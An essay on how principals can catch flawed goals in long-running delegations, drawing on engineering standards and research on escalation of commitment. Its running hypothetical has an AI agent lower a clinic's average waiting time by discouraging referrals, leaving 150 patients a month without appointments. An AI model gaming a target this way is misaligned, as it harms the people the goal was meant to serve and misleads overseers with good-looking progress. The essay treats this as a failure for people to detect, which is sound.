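# Independent reviewers and self-review for catching flawed goals in long-running delegations

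## What is being reviewed, and who can review it

In a delegation, one party pursues a goal for another over a long period with little supervision. For example, a foundation might pay for a five-year research programme, or a company might set an AI system to work on its software for a month. The principal is the person or body that sets the goal and can change or end the delegation. The agent is the person or AI system that carries out the work. At occasional review points, the principal has to decide whether the work should continue. A decision to let it continue is a re-approval.

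To re-approve a delegation soundly, a principal needs to judge both whether the agent is doing the work well and whether the goal still deserves the work. Progress is usually measured and the worth of a goal seldom is, so it is easy to re-approve a delegation on progress alone. The principal can reconsider the goal alone, which is self-review, or bring in an independent reviewer, someone who did not set the goal, does not carry it out and does not depend on those who do. Self-review takes less effort, and the principal knows the history. An independent reviewer knows less of it but had no part in the reasoning that produced the goal.

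AI agents have made the choice a practical one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Their research group's measures include the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so the horizon shows how big a job one can hand over but is a poor guide to how long the software runs. An agent that can take on longer jobs can do more between human checks. Estimates of the horizon are approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the group's analysis and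 found that the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Suppose the director of an outpatient clinic gives an AI agent twelve months to cut the clinic's average waiting time. The agent runs the booking system and writes to patients and to the family doctors who refer them. The director checks in at months three, six and nine, and decides each time whether to let the agent continue. The director never considered that the agent could easily meet the target by discouraging referrals.

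Suppose that 400 patients join the list each month. A hundred are urgent and wait 10 days; the other 300 are routine and wait 60. The average is 47.5 days. The agent now sends the referring doctors a longer form for routine cases and a gloomy letter about delays, and half of the routine referrals stop coming. Even if every remaining patient waits exactly as long as before, the average drops to 40 days. The clinic sees nobody sooner, and 150 people a month who would have had an appointment have none. (In practice the shorter queue would also move faster, which would make the figure look better still.)

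### Three ways for a goal to be flawed

A flawed goal is one that, pursued as stated, would not serve what the principal wants on reflection or would do unacceptable harm. Most directors would reject a short queue that came from turning patients away. If a director cared only about the published average, even on reflection, the goal would still be flawed because of the harm to patients who went untreated.

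Some goals are wrong from the start. Perhaps missed follow-ups harm the clinic's patients more than the wait for a first appointment does, and the director had the figures that show this all along. A reviewer can find such a flaw without anything new happening, but only by looking at old facts differently. A principal who rereads the original case for the goal may find it convincing again.

Other goals are sound when the principal sets them and go bad later. In month five a neighbouring clinic closes, and the sensible aim becomes taking in as many of its patients as possible, even if the average wait goes up. Reused software can have a similar problem. In its standard on software checking, IEEE (2005) asks for special care when a program written for one set of users' needs is reused for another, or when nobody knows any longer what the original needs were. Finding this kind of flaw depends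 more on new information than on fresh thinking. The agent may well get the information first, since it reads the doctors' letters, but that helps only if it passes the information on and the principal connects it with the goal.

Another flaw is a measurable target that no longer serves its purpose, as with the discouraged referrals. The director wanted prompt care and chose the average wait as the target because it can be counted. For a while, the average wait fell as care improved. An evening session, for example, shortens the wait because more people get treated. Then the agent found an easier way to lower the number, by discouraging referrals. With this flaw, the progress report looks best when the damage is greatest, so a reviewer who sees only the average wait at month six will conclude that the work is going well. Catching the problem requires a figure from outside the target, here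 the count of referrals.

The boundaries between these flaws are rough. The clinic's target was arguably wrong from the start, since the loophole existed on the first day. The division is still useful because a reviewer needs something different to see each flaw: another reading of the old facts, information about what has changed, or a measure that the agent is not trying to improve.

### Building the right thing and building it right

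Many delegations fail even though nothing is wrong with the goal. If the clinic's agent double-books the Tuesday sessions or counts each wait from the wrong date, it has made an execution error, which is a mistake in carrying out a goal, whether or not the goal is sound. The remedy is to correct the work and leave the goal unchanged.

Engineers separate the two problems by distinguishing verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product is the right one for its users. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) states, with credit to IEEE, that validation ensures that "you built the right thing" and verification ensures that "you built it right".

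The IEEE text is less tidy than the slogan because it contains two definitions of validation. The older one, which IEEE traces to a 1990 glossary, covers only whether a system "satisfies specified requirements". The other adds that the product must "solve the right problem" and meet its intended use and its users' needs. The clinic agent's work passes under the older definition, since the director required a lower average wait and got one, but fails under the fuller definition because the patients needed appointments. The current edition, IEEE (2025), applies to hardware and whole systems as well as software, and still covers both whether products conform to requirements and whether they satisfy intended use and user needs.

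Whether a failure counts as an execution error also depends on what the principal wrote down. If the director had asked for shorter waits without any fall in referrals, the gloomy letters would have broken the instruction, and anyone comparing the referral counts could have caught it. The director did not include that condition, so the letters faithfully carried out a flawed goal. A principal who has noticed a flaw can often add a condition that rules it out, which verification can then check. But verification does not help with the harder task of noticing the flaw.

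Even validation in the fuller sense does not cover whether a goal is worth pursuing. NASA has its reviewers read the concept studies and early requirements, form their own understanding of what the project has committed to deliver, and use that to validate the more detailed documents. The reviewers take the commitment itself as given. Someone who reviews the goal of a delegation has to ask whether the commitment still makes sense. They have no specification to consult for that, so they must rely on the principal's reasons and the state of the world.

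The engineers' advice on timing does carry over. IEEE calls for checking to run in parallel with development. At major milestones, the reviewers pool their results as evidence on whether to proceed to the next stage, which is close to a re-approval. NASA notes that a defect costs more to fix once the project has settled the documents that contain it. A clinic director who questions the target in month three has to withdraw some letters, but by month nine the family doctors may be in the habit of referring their patients elsewhere or not referring them at all.

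### Independent of whom, and in what way

A volume from the National Academies Press describes independence as the "most misunderstood" feature of this sort of review. This may be partly because the word covers several arrangements, and a reviewer can have some without the others. IEEE distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as does NASA's later standard.

Technical independence means that the reviewers take no part in developing the product and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the proposed system solves it. IEEE's reason is that people too close to a solution overlook subtle errors in it. Reviewers should also use their own tools or test any they share with the developers, since a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product. At the clinic, a reviewer who takes every figure from the agent's own dashboard doesn't meet this requirement,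 even if she is independent in other ways.

Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers is responsible for the review. The reviewers choose what to examine, which methods to use and what schedule to follow. They report their findings to developers and managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. If the clinic's director tells a reviewer to look only at the booking software, the reviewer lacks this freedom and will probably never see the letters.

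Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls the review's budget, so nobody inside can divert its money. This matters because, according to a warning in the National Academies volume, critical deadlines and tight budgets can press managers into cutting review just when more of it is needed.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on these scales. The grades in the table are IEEE's, and the clinic versions are invented.

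| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | An outside body with its own budget |
| Modified | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous | Separate staff and budget, but the reviewer reports to the contractor that runs the project |
| Integrated | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous | An outside body whose staff work beside the project team every day |
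| Internal | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | A colleague from the same department who had no hand in the project |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | A colleague who sits with the project team and checks that it follows procedure |

According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical form when a failure could kill people, end the mission or cause large financial losses.

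These definitions need one adjustment for reviewing a goal. Software reviewers mainly need independence from the developer, who corresponds to the agent. When the goal is in question, the principal may be the one who is mistaken, so the reviewer needs independence from the principal too. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page from an older version of the agency's software handbook, illustrates the difference. NASA funds and manages these reviews separately from the project under review, but uses its own facility as the sole provider. That seems to put reviewers in a good position to find out whether flight software works, but a weaker one to argue that NASA should not fly the mission. Similarly, a reviewer of the clinic's target needs independence from the director as well as from the AI agent, which is awkward because the director is the person most likely to hire the reviewer.

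Technical independence mainly protects against correlated error, in which two reviewers miss the same flaws more often than chance would produce. Managerial and financial independence protect against capture, in which a reviewer comes to favour the interests of the people under review. A reviewer with all three kinds of independence may still show deference, withholding or softening an objection because of the principal's standing or known view.

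Independence also has a drawback, because outsiders lack knowledge that insiders have and the judgement needs. IEEE acknowledges this in its account of the internal form. Reviewers from the developer's own organisation tend to share the assumptions that hid an error from the developers, but they know the system, and IEEE allows for cases in which that knowledge matters more than objectivity. Suppose that referrals to the clinic fell last spring because one busy family doctor retired. Everyone at the clinic knows this, but an outside reviewer who doesn't may blame the target, which would be a false alarm if the target is sound.

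It is harder to tell from the engineering record how much an outsider gains in exchange. Another page of the NASA handbook reports that the Space Shuttle and International Space Station programmes found issues well into operations, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both programmes, and that new tools and perspectives reveal more such problems. This account comes from the programme that supplies the reviews. It does not separate the effect of an outsider's perspective from the effects of extra time and better tools. The problems were also in the systems, and the mission itself was not in dispute.

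### What existing reviewers examine

Reviewers outside software engineering look at different things. A doctor giving a second opinion examines another doctor's diagnosis or proposed treatment. An auditor checks whether records and practices comply with a standard. A devil's advocate looks for weaknesses in a proposal because the group has assigned them to argue against it, whatever they privately think. A red team attacks a plan or system as an adversary would, to find out how it could fail.

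Evidence about these reviewers does not necessarily apply to the review of goals, and evidence about auditors needs the most caution. The IEEE definitions of an audit that NASA reproduces centre on compliance with "specifications, standards, contractual agreements, or other criteria", which is close to verification. An auditor at the clinic would confirm that the agent had calculated the average correctly and that the fall from 47.5 days to 40 was real. If the director then re-approved the goal because the report was clean, the audit would have done harm. An auditor could test a goal under "other criteria", but somebody else would have to supply the criterion. Auditing is more useful as a guide to keeping reviewers independent of the people who pay them.

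Second opinions differ in how much they examine the goal. A radiologist who rereads a scan is checking whether a colleague read it correctly, and hardly needs to consider the goal of treatment. A surgeon who considers whether an operation is worth having must weigh what the patient hopes to get from it, which is much closer to the principal's problem. Decisions to stop or continue are closer still, such as a bank's decision about a struggling borrower or a company's decision about a product that is two years late. In these cases, someone chose the course, has already spent money on it, and must now judge whether it was a good idea.

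## Self-review: how well people check goals they set themselves

A principal who reviews her own goal has a stake in the answer, because if the goal is flawed, she chose badly and has spent money on a mistake. She also checks the goal with the same beliefs that led her to choose it, so she would find her own argument familiar and agreeable even if she had no pride to protect. Psychologists have studied the first problem mostly through experiments on failing investments, and the second through experiments on logic problems.

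### Responsibility for a failing investment

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course because one chose it. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes the 1976 experiment in which the organisational psychologist Barry Staw first demonstrated it. Business students played an executive at a struggling company and read ten years of sales and profit figures for its two divisions. Each student gave an extra $10 million of research money to one division. Staw then showed them results for the next five fictional years. For half the students, the chosen division had recovered and the other had sunk further. For the rest, it was the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the divisions. A comparison group skipped the first choice and read that somebody else had made it.

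Among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those who got bad news put 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) into their division, compared with 46.0% (about $9 million) for those who got good news. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the choice.

Putting more money into a failing division is not necessarily a mistake, because that division may be the one that research would help. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, so they could defend either choice. The evidence of bias comes from comparing the groups, since students looking at the same figures should divide the money in the same way whoever made the first choice.

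Later researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. Armstrong and colleagues expected to find it in marketing decisions too, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, students who got bad news reinvested 54.1% and students who got good news reinvested 55.2%. These experiments cannot show whether responsibility matters, because all the students made the first choice themselves and none inherited it. But the students paid almost no attention to whether their choice had worked. That would be worrying in a principal at a review point, although the students had so little information that ignoring the news was defensible.

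Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's scenario into Polish and kept the group that inherited the choice. They analysed answers from 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Responsibility made no detectable difference, and people put more money into whichever division was doing better. The sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

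Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step, partly because explaining a choice also makes people remember the information better. The change may matter because a real principal has usually had to argue for her goal, perhaps to a board or a funder, which makes Staw's version closer to her situation.

Other attempts had mixed results. Using standard methods from experimental economics, Martens and Orzen (2021) found in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas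 of replications, lists the Polish failure and a 2022 experiment with a mixed outcome.

Responsibility is also only one possible cause of escalation. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to pool the results of more than 160 studies and compare the explanations researchers had proposed over 35 years. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent money and time. A new clinic director who took over the target at month six would inherit that spending, even though she had not chosen the target. The review came out before the replications of 2021 and later, so it cannot settle how large the responsibility effect is. On present evidence, the effect seems real in some conditions, most plausibly when the principal has lost something, but Staw's gap of 19 percentage points is a poor guide to its usual size.

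Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, did find a responsibility effect, and examined whether it comes from how people search for information or how they judge it. In three experiments, people responsible for a failing choice looked for much the same information as people who had not made the choice, but they gave more credit to information that favoured reinvesting. This explained part of the extra money they put in.

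A clinic director might ask for the right figure, the referral count, and see that 150 patients a month are missing. She might well attribute the loss to the season and re-approve the target.

Itamar Simonson and Staw's 1992 comparison of ways to reduce escalation included making people answer for how they reached a decision. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of this method in 2021. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran a second experiment that put more pressure on people to account for their decisions.

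### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people judge arguments, a part of self-review that these investment experiments did not cover. Participants assessed their own arguments, believing that someone else had written them.

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online. For each problem, they picked one of five answers and wrote down why. Immediately afterwards, they saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their earlier answer, plus a different answer and an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

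For four of the problems, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the opposing argument. For the remaining problem, they credited the participant with an answer the participant had not given, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as the stranger's. Participants who had originally been right saw a common wrong answer presented as their own, and those who had been wrong saw the right one.

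At the end, the researchers explained the trick, asked who had noticed, and excluded the 53% who said they had. Of the remaining 108 people, 56% had rejected the argument they had written themselves a few minutes before. They were also fairly good at choosing which arguments to reject. Among people whose original answer was wrong, 66% rejected their own argument, compared with 41% of people whose original answer was right. The share holding the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

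The second experiment, with 174 people, included something much closer to ordinary self-review. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and had the chance to change their minds. Only 23 did, while 141 kept their first answer. People with wrong answers were scarcely more likely to change (17%) than people with right ones (13%). Participants were then shown their own argument as if it were someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected it 58% of the time, and again they rejected more arguments for wrong answers (69%) than for right ones (43%). They improved only when they thought the argument was someone else's, not when they first reconsidered the problem.

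About half of the participants noticed the swap (46% in the second experiment), and the headline figures exclude them. Their first answers had more often been correct, so the remaining sample contains too many weak arguments. This probably makes little difference. About 53% of all first answers to the swapped problems in the first experiment were correct, and applying the two rejection rates to that mix gives an overall rejection rate of about 53% instead of 56%. But this assumes that the people who noticed would otherwise have judged like those who did not, which nobody can check.

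A larger difficulty in applying the result is that the swap changed two things at once. Participants thought that a stranger had written the argument and that they were on the other side. Trouche and colleagues attribute much of the effect to disagreement, because people examine an argument more carefully when they reject its conclusion. A director who still believes in her target may therefore gain very little by pretending that somebody else proposed it.

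The participants also rejected around four in ten of their own sound arguments, which would be false alarms in a review of goals. Logic problems have correct answers that follow from the premises, but a director deciding what her clinic should aim for has no such answer to check against. The experiments give good reason to distrust a principal's feeling that her case still holds up, but they are weaker evidence of how often the goal behind the case is flawed.

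### What the principal knows that a reviewer does not

Often nobody else can do the whole review, despite these strong reasons for taking it away from the principal. Whether a goal is flawed depends partly on what the principal wants on reflection, and only she can do that reflecting. Perhaps the director picked the average wait because a regional health board publishes it, and would happily let routine patients wait longer if urgent ones came in sooner. An outside reviewer could only learn this by asking her.

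She knows the history and also has the authority to act. If she decides the target is wrong, she can withdraw the letters the next day, whereas an outsider who reaches the same conclusion still has to persuade her. Self-review also takes little effort, so she could do it monthly instead of quarterly.

Self-review should work best when circumstances have changed since the goal was set. If the neighbouring clinic closes in month five, the director can drop the target without admitting that it was a mistake in January. She has more reason to defend a target that was wrong from the start, because dropping it would mean admitting the mistake.

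But her sense of what she wants is less reliable than it feels. Trouche and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which people rated their agreement with moral statements, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. More than half of the participants often missed the change and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said. A director asked in month nine why she chose the target could easily give a good reason that was never hers. She would do better to write down at the outset what the target is for, without mentioning the target, such as "people who need an appointment get one soon". At the review, she can then compare the results with that sentence instead of with her memory.

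The principal's advantage is also limited to knowing what she wants. The patients who never got an appointment know more than she does about the harm the target has done.

### Procedures for a second look

Most people who want to judge fairly tell themselves to be objective. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared this with a more specific instruction. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty assessed two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People told to be as unbiased as possible still found the study on their own side more convincing. The bias largely disappeared among people told to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

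This instruction is promising for the problem that Schultze and colleagues identified, because it acts on how people judge information once they have it. Lord and colleagues tested it on opinions about a public policy, which are closer to a goal than a numerical estimate is. But their participants had not set the policy or spent money on it, so the experiment does not show that the instruction works on a principal who has their own goal to defend.

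The clinic director's report shows that the average wait fell from 47.5 days to 40. To consider the opposite, she imagines that the average had instead risen to 50 days because a hundred extra routine patients had joined the list each month, each waiting the usual 60 days. She would have objected that no one was waiting longer than before and that the clinic was just seeing more people with routine complaints. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall, so she needs to know who has joined the list before she takes credit for it.

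The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem and set out its steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). After a team hears the plan, its leader announces that the project has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons are listed, and the leader uses the list to strengthen the plan. A principal on her own can still write down reasons, but she misses those that other people would have thought of.

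Klein drew support from *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, which found that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as only possible. Fuller explanations are not necessarily more accurate, however. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010), by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, tested the premortem more directly. Participants assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic, and the premortem reduced their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did. But the participants had not written the plan themselves, and lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been overconfident.

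The standard wording also draws attention away from flaws in the goal itself. Told that the project has failed, the clinic director will most likely imagine that waiting times did not come down. She will think of reasons the agent might miss the target, such as software faults and staff shortages, when the real danger is that the agent hits it. A better prompt would be: "It is month twelve. The average wait is lower than you hoped, and you wish you had never set this target. What happened?" A fairly natural answer is that patients gave up or never got in. Veinott and colleagues did not test this version, but it at least directs attention to the goal.

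A simpler method is for the principal to write down her verdict and reasons, then judge the goal afresh on a fixed later date before rereading them. The hope is that her original argument will have become less familiar. The best-known evidence concerns estimates. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) found in *Measuring the Crowd Within* that averaging two guesses at a factual question improved accuracy more when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came immediately. A target she has announced to her staff is harder to forget than a guess, and however long she waits, she is still judging a goal she chose herself.

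Waiting also does harm if the agent keeps working. At 150 lost referrals a month, three weeks of reflection would leave roughly another hundred patients without an appointment. The director could avoid most of that by stopping the letters and the longer form as soon as she begins to doubt the target, and letting the agent run the booking system while she thinks.

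## Letting a new person decide whether to continue

If the director cannot trust her own second look, the clinic's board could have someone who took no part in setting the target decide at month six whether the agent continues. The director would stay in charge of everything else. This goes further than giving her an adviser, because she no longer makes the final decision. Researchers have studied this arrangement in decisions similar to re-approval, where a project is under way, the news is bad, and somebody has to decide whether to stop it.

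### Executives with a failing product

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to continue with a failing new product, and found a strong bias towards continuing. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of the executives carried on, depending on the condition. All 20 academic experts who saw the financial information for the same decision chose to stop.

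The 1997 experiments also tested five decision aids. Better information did not greatly reduce the bias, and neither did asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Having executives commit at launch to a ready-made rule reduced it more, as did bringing in a new decision maker when the time came to stop or continue. Of these two, the new decision maker was marginally more effective. No aid brought commitment down to the level of the control condition, where 27 of 41 managers stopped.

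Better information had only a weak effect on these executives, but they already had enough to see that the product was failing. A clinic director who has seen only the average wait lacks that kind of evidence, and the referral count might well change her mind, or her replacement's. The experiments show that a new person is more willing to act on bad news, but the replacement still needs to get that news.

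Biyalogorsky and colleagues studied why a newcomer is more willing to stop a project. Their 142 participants, business students and middle managers, read about a valve maker considering a $2.5 million launch. Some decided whether to launch, knowing that success would speed up their careers, and then took charge of the product. Others gave anonymous estimates to a boss who made the decision, and spent the next two years of the scenario on another project. Everyone who went on to the second decision, whether to continue, then learned that an unfixable production fault had cut the product's market share. Selling the equipment would now bring in more than continuing. Of the 130 people in the analysis, 52% continued anyway.

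People who had been optimistic at the start read the later market figures too favourably, and the researchers found no difference between those who had made the launch decision and those who had not. The researchers concluded that people can escalate their commitment to a project without being responsible for the original choice, and recommended that someone with no prior beliefs about the project decide whether to continue.

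Their evidence that early beliefs matter is stronger than their evidence that responsibility does not. Before they allowed for people's updated beliefs, the odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high among those who had made the launch decision. Afterwards the estimate was still about 2.2 times, but the margin of error included no effect. So responsibility may matter too, which would fit the mixed results from Staw's investment experiment.

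At the clinic, a deputy who helped plan the target in January and thought it was a good idea wouldn't count as new, because the deputy is about as optimistic about it as the director, even though only the director approved it. A manager from another clinic would be a better choice, at least until the director gives her the original argument for the target.

### Stopping rules and near misses

A stopping rule takes fewer resources than bringing in a new person. The principal states in advance what result would end the project, before she has anything to defend. Getting her to obey the rule is difficult, however. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recount that some of the executives in the 1997 experiments ignored the rules they had written for themselves.

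Ready-made rules did better there, but Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found a situation where they backfire. Liang adapted the valve case for 128 business students and gave half of them a rule that the product must hold at least 25% of the market. After two years it held 23.75%, yet 69% of new decision makers who knew the rule continued, compared with 35% of those who had no rule. Among people who had launched the product themselves, 77% of those with the rule and 67% of those without it continued, which was not a significant difference.

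Liang argues that the minimum becomes a small goal of its own, and that people who have nearly reached a goal want to press on. A second experiment used much worse results, with a minimum of 10% and a market share of 9.5%. Again, new decision makers continued more often with the rule (56%) than without it (25%). The groups were small. Liang also tested only near misses, so decision makers might be more likely to drop a product far below its minimum. Part of the difference from the 1997 experiments may be that the executives there had committed themselves to the rule at launch, whereas Liang's newcomers inherited it.

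Suppose the clinic's rule is to withdraw the gloomy letters and the longer form if routine referrals fall below 270 a month, and the count is 262. A newcomer could easily decide that 262 is close enough to continue. It would be safer for the letters and the form to stop automatically at any count below 270, so that somebody has to make a case for restarting them. If the drop turns out to be due to a family doctor's retirement, the pause will have done little harm.

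The choice of figure matters even more. A rule that ends the project unless the average wait falls below 45 days would not stop the agent here, because it meets that target by driving patients away.

### When the original decision maker does better

Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, found conditions in which the usual advice to change the decision maker is wrong. The researchers presented the first decision in terms of real options. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a step such as expanding or abandoning a project later, when more is known. Across several studies, people who made the initial assessment this way saw later bad news about the key event as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. The researchers advise keeping the same decision maker in such cases.

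A likely reason is that, with options, the decision maker knows in advance which event to watch and what she may do after it. If the event goes badly, she recognises it as the result she was waiting for, whereas a newcomer sees the same result as one line in a report.

The director could therefore make her own later review easier by writing the delegation differently. "Cut the average waiting time over twelve months" commits her to a year and sets no conditions for reconsidering. She could instead write: "Try the new referral process for three months. If we still get about 400 referrals a month and urgent patients wait no longer than 10 days, we can extend it to month six. Otherwise we drop it or choose another target." She would then have planned for the possibility of stopping at month three, and could do so without admitting that January's decision was a mistake.

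But a director can only name an event she has thought of. If she overlooked the risk to referrals, she would probably have written an option about staffing or software costs. Options framing should therefore help most with foreseeable changes. She still has a reason to let somebody else look for flaws she did not foresee.

Options can also become an excuse to wait. In *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, Zardkoohi (2004) examined the concern that unconstrained options encourage people to keep failing projects alive. Zardkoohi argued that this danger lies mainly in regulated or non-profit organisations, which include many clinics, and that people need to be free to choose when to use an option to get the most from it. A fixed date at month three gives up some of that freedom to make the director decide.

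Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, also recommended that organisations keep the original decision maker, but for a different reason. They ran their experiment in an engineering company with 123 employees who had managerial experience. The employees responded to a scenario, with no real money at stake. In the scenario, the company had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and spent $60,000 of it, and a competitor now looked likely to win. Each employee could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything, which meant an expected loss of $80,000.

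Half of the participants read that they had authorised the spending, and half read that a predecessor had. The feedback either praised the judgement behind the decision or called that judgement poor and the result a possible disaster. Staw and Ross had recommended reassurance, on the theory that people who feel safe find it easier to give up.

| Who authorised the spending | Continued after reassurance | Continued after blame |
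|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Reassurance had the opposite effect to what Staw and Ross expected. New decision makers were less likely to continue than the responsible employees, but only when the feedback was kind. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of the responsible employees and 45% of the new decision makers continued, a small difference. Barton and colleagues concluded that a company might do better to keep the original manager and be blunt about disappointing results.

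The data don't fully support that advice. The figure was 31% for blamed managers and 50% for newcomers, but with only about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also changed the wording of the choice along with the feedback, so that reassured employees could "save" the remaining $40,000 while blamed employees had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. And nobody in the scenario could hide the bad news, which a manager who expects blame may well do.

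### What happened in banks

Lending gives better evidence about real decisions, because a banker who made a loan must later judge whether the borrower can repay it. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior executives predicted how much the banks set aside for loan losses. This fits the idea that newcomers admit to bad loans more readily. Newcomers may also have a selfish reason to admit to them early, while their predecessors still get the blame.

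McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, examined a bank's attempt to reduce escalation in its commercial lending. Closer monitoring and changes of decision maker both reduced it. But some lenders resisted downgrading risky borrowers when a downgrade would prompt the bank to intervene, and they escalated their commitment to them. The safeguard therefore missed some of the cases that most needed it, because the lenders it was meant to check also assigned the ratings that triggered it.

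The clinic would make the same mistake if its board promised to bring in a new decision maker whenever the director reported a serious problem with referrals. The director would then have a reason to describe the missing patients as a seasonal dip. The board would do better to get the referral count directly from the family doctors, or to set the date of the change in advance so that it happens whatever she reports.

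*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a fixed date of this kind at a multinational bank in Argentina, which had a policy of moving its loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Officers rated each borrower's risk every month, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of other banks and with later defaults. By the end of the second year, the officers' ratings had become too optimistic and gave the bank little information. Borrowers with the best rating defaulted as often as those one grade lower, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a successor was about to arrive, the default rates of the two grades differed by 28 percentage points.

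The ratings improved even where the bank did not move the officer during the third year, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer firms, but the reduction was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the problem. Successors faced no such penalty for reporting bad news in their first six months. A director who knows in January that someone else will decide at month six has a similar reason to mention the missing referrals herself at month five.

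Expecting a newcomer can also make people less honest at the start. The American Accounting Association's *Does changing decision-makers in midstream inhibit initial cost underestimates for capital projects?* describes an experiment that Alexander Brüggen and Joan Luft ran with 84 business students. In each round, two students proposed projects to a third, who funded one of them. Halfway through, either the same person or a different one decided whether to keep paying. Proposers understated their costs by 5.22 experimental dollars on average when they knew a different person would decide, compared with 3.66 when the same person would. The newcomers were more sceptical, as in earlier research, but they faced larger overruns.

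The bank and the experiment differ in whether a bad forecast affects the forecaster's reputation. The bank's officers stayed for years, and their superiors could see what an officer's successor had found. Brüggen and Luft reshuffled the groups after every round, so participants gained little from a reputation for honest forecasting. If a software company promises the clinic a 20-day cut in waiting times to win the contract, the board should keep the promise on file and give it to whoever decides at month six whether to continue.

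Handing the work to a new person can also make it unclear who is responsible for a bad result. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, argue that rotating bank officers disciplines them when the bank can verify what each one did. When the information is soft, meaning nobody else can check it, the bank cannot tell whether the officer or the successor is to blame for a bad loan, and both can slack. The goodwill of family doctors is soft information. If it collapses in month eight, the director and the newcomer can each blame the other. Recording the referral counts on the day of the handover would settle part of that dispute.

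### Replacing the director or adding a second person

An adviser leaves the decision with the director, so the findings about new decision makers do not apply directly. The director will judge the advice with the same optimism she brings to the reports. She also already knows the clinic, whereas a replacement would have to learn about it from her.

A third arrangement lets the work go ahead only if a second person agrees. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a European bank where loan officers could approve safer loans alone but needed a risk manager's approval for riskier ones. The officers earned more by lending more, while the risk managers earned a fixed salary. Berg compared loans on either side of the approval threshold, and loans before and after the bank widened the requirement in May 2009. The risk managers' involvement cut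 defaults by more than half. Berg also tracked applications in which an officer had altered the entries to avoid review, and the result was much the same after accounting for them.

These were decisions to start a loan, so there was no earlier investment to defend. The risk managers also rejected about a fifth of the applications they saw, and the default rate does not show how many of those applicants would have repaid. Still, the study shows that a second person with the power to refuse can help a great deal without taking over the whole job.

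At the clinic, replacing the decision maker makes most sense when the facts are clear and the director is unlikely to act on them. For example, by month six the referral count might be down by 150, and she might have already told the health board that the project is a success. A manager from another clinic could compare the count with the purpose the director wrote down in January and decide in an afternoon whether to continue.

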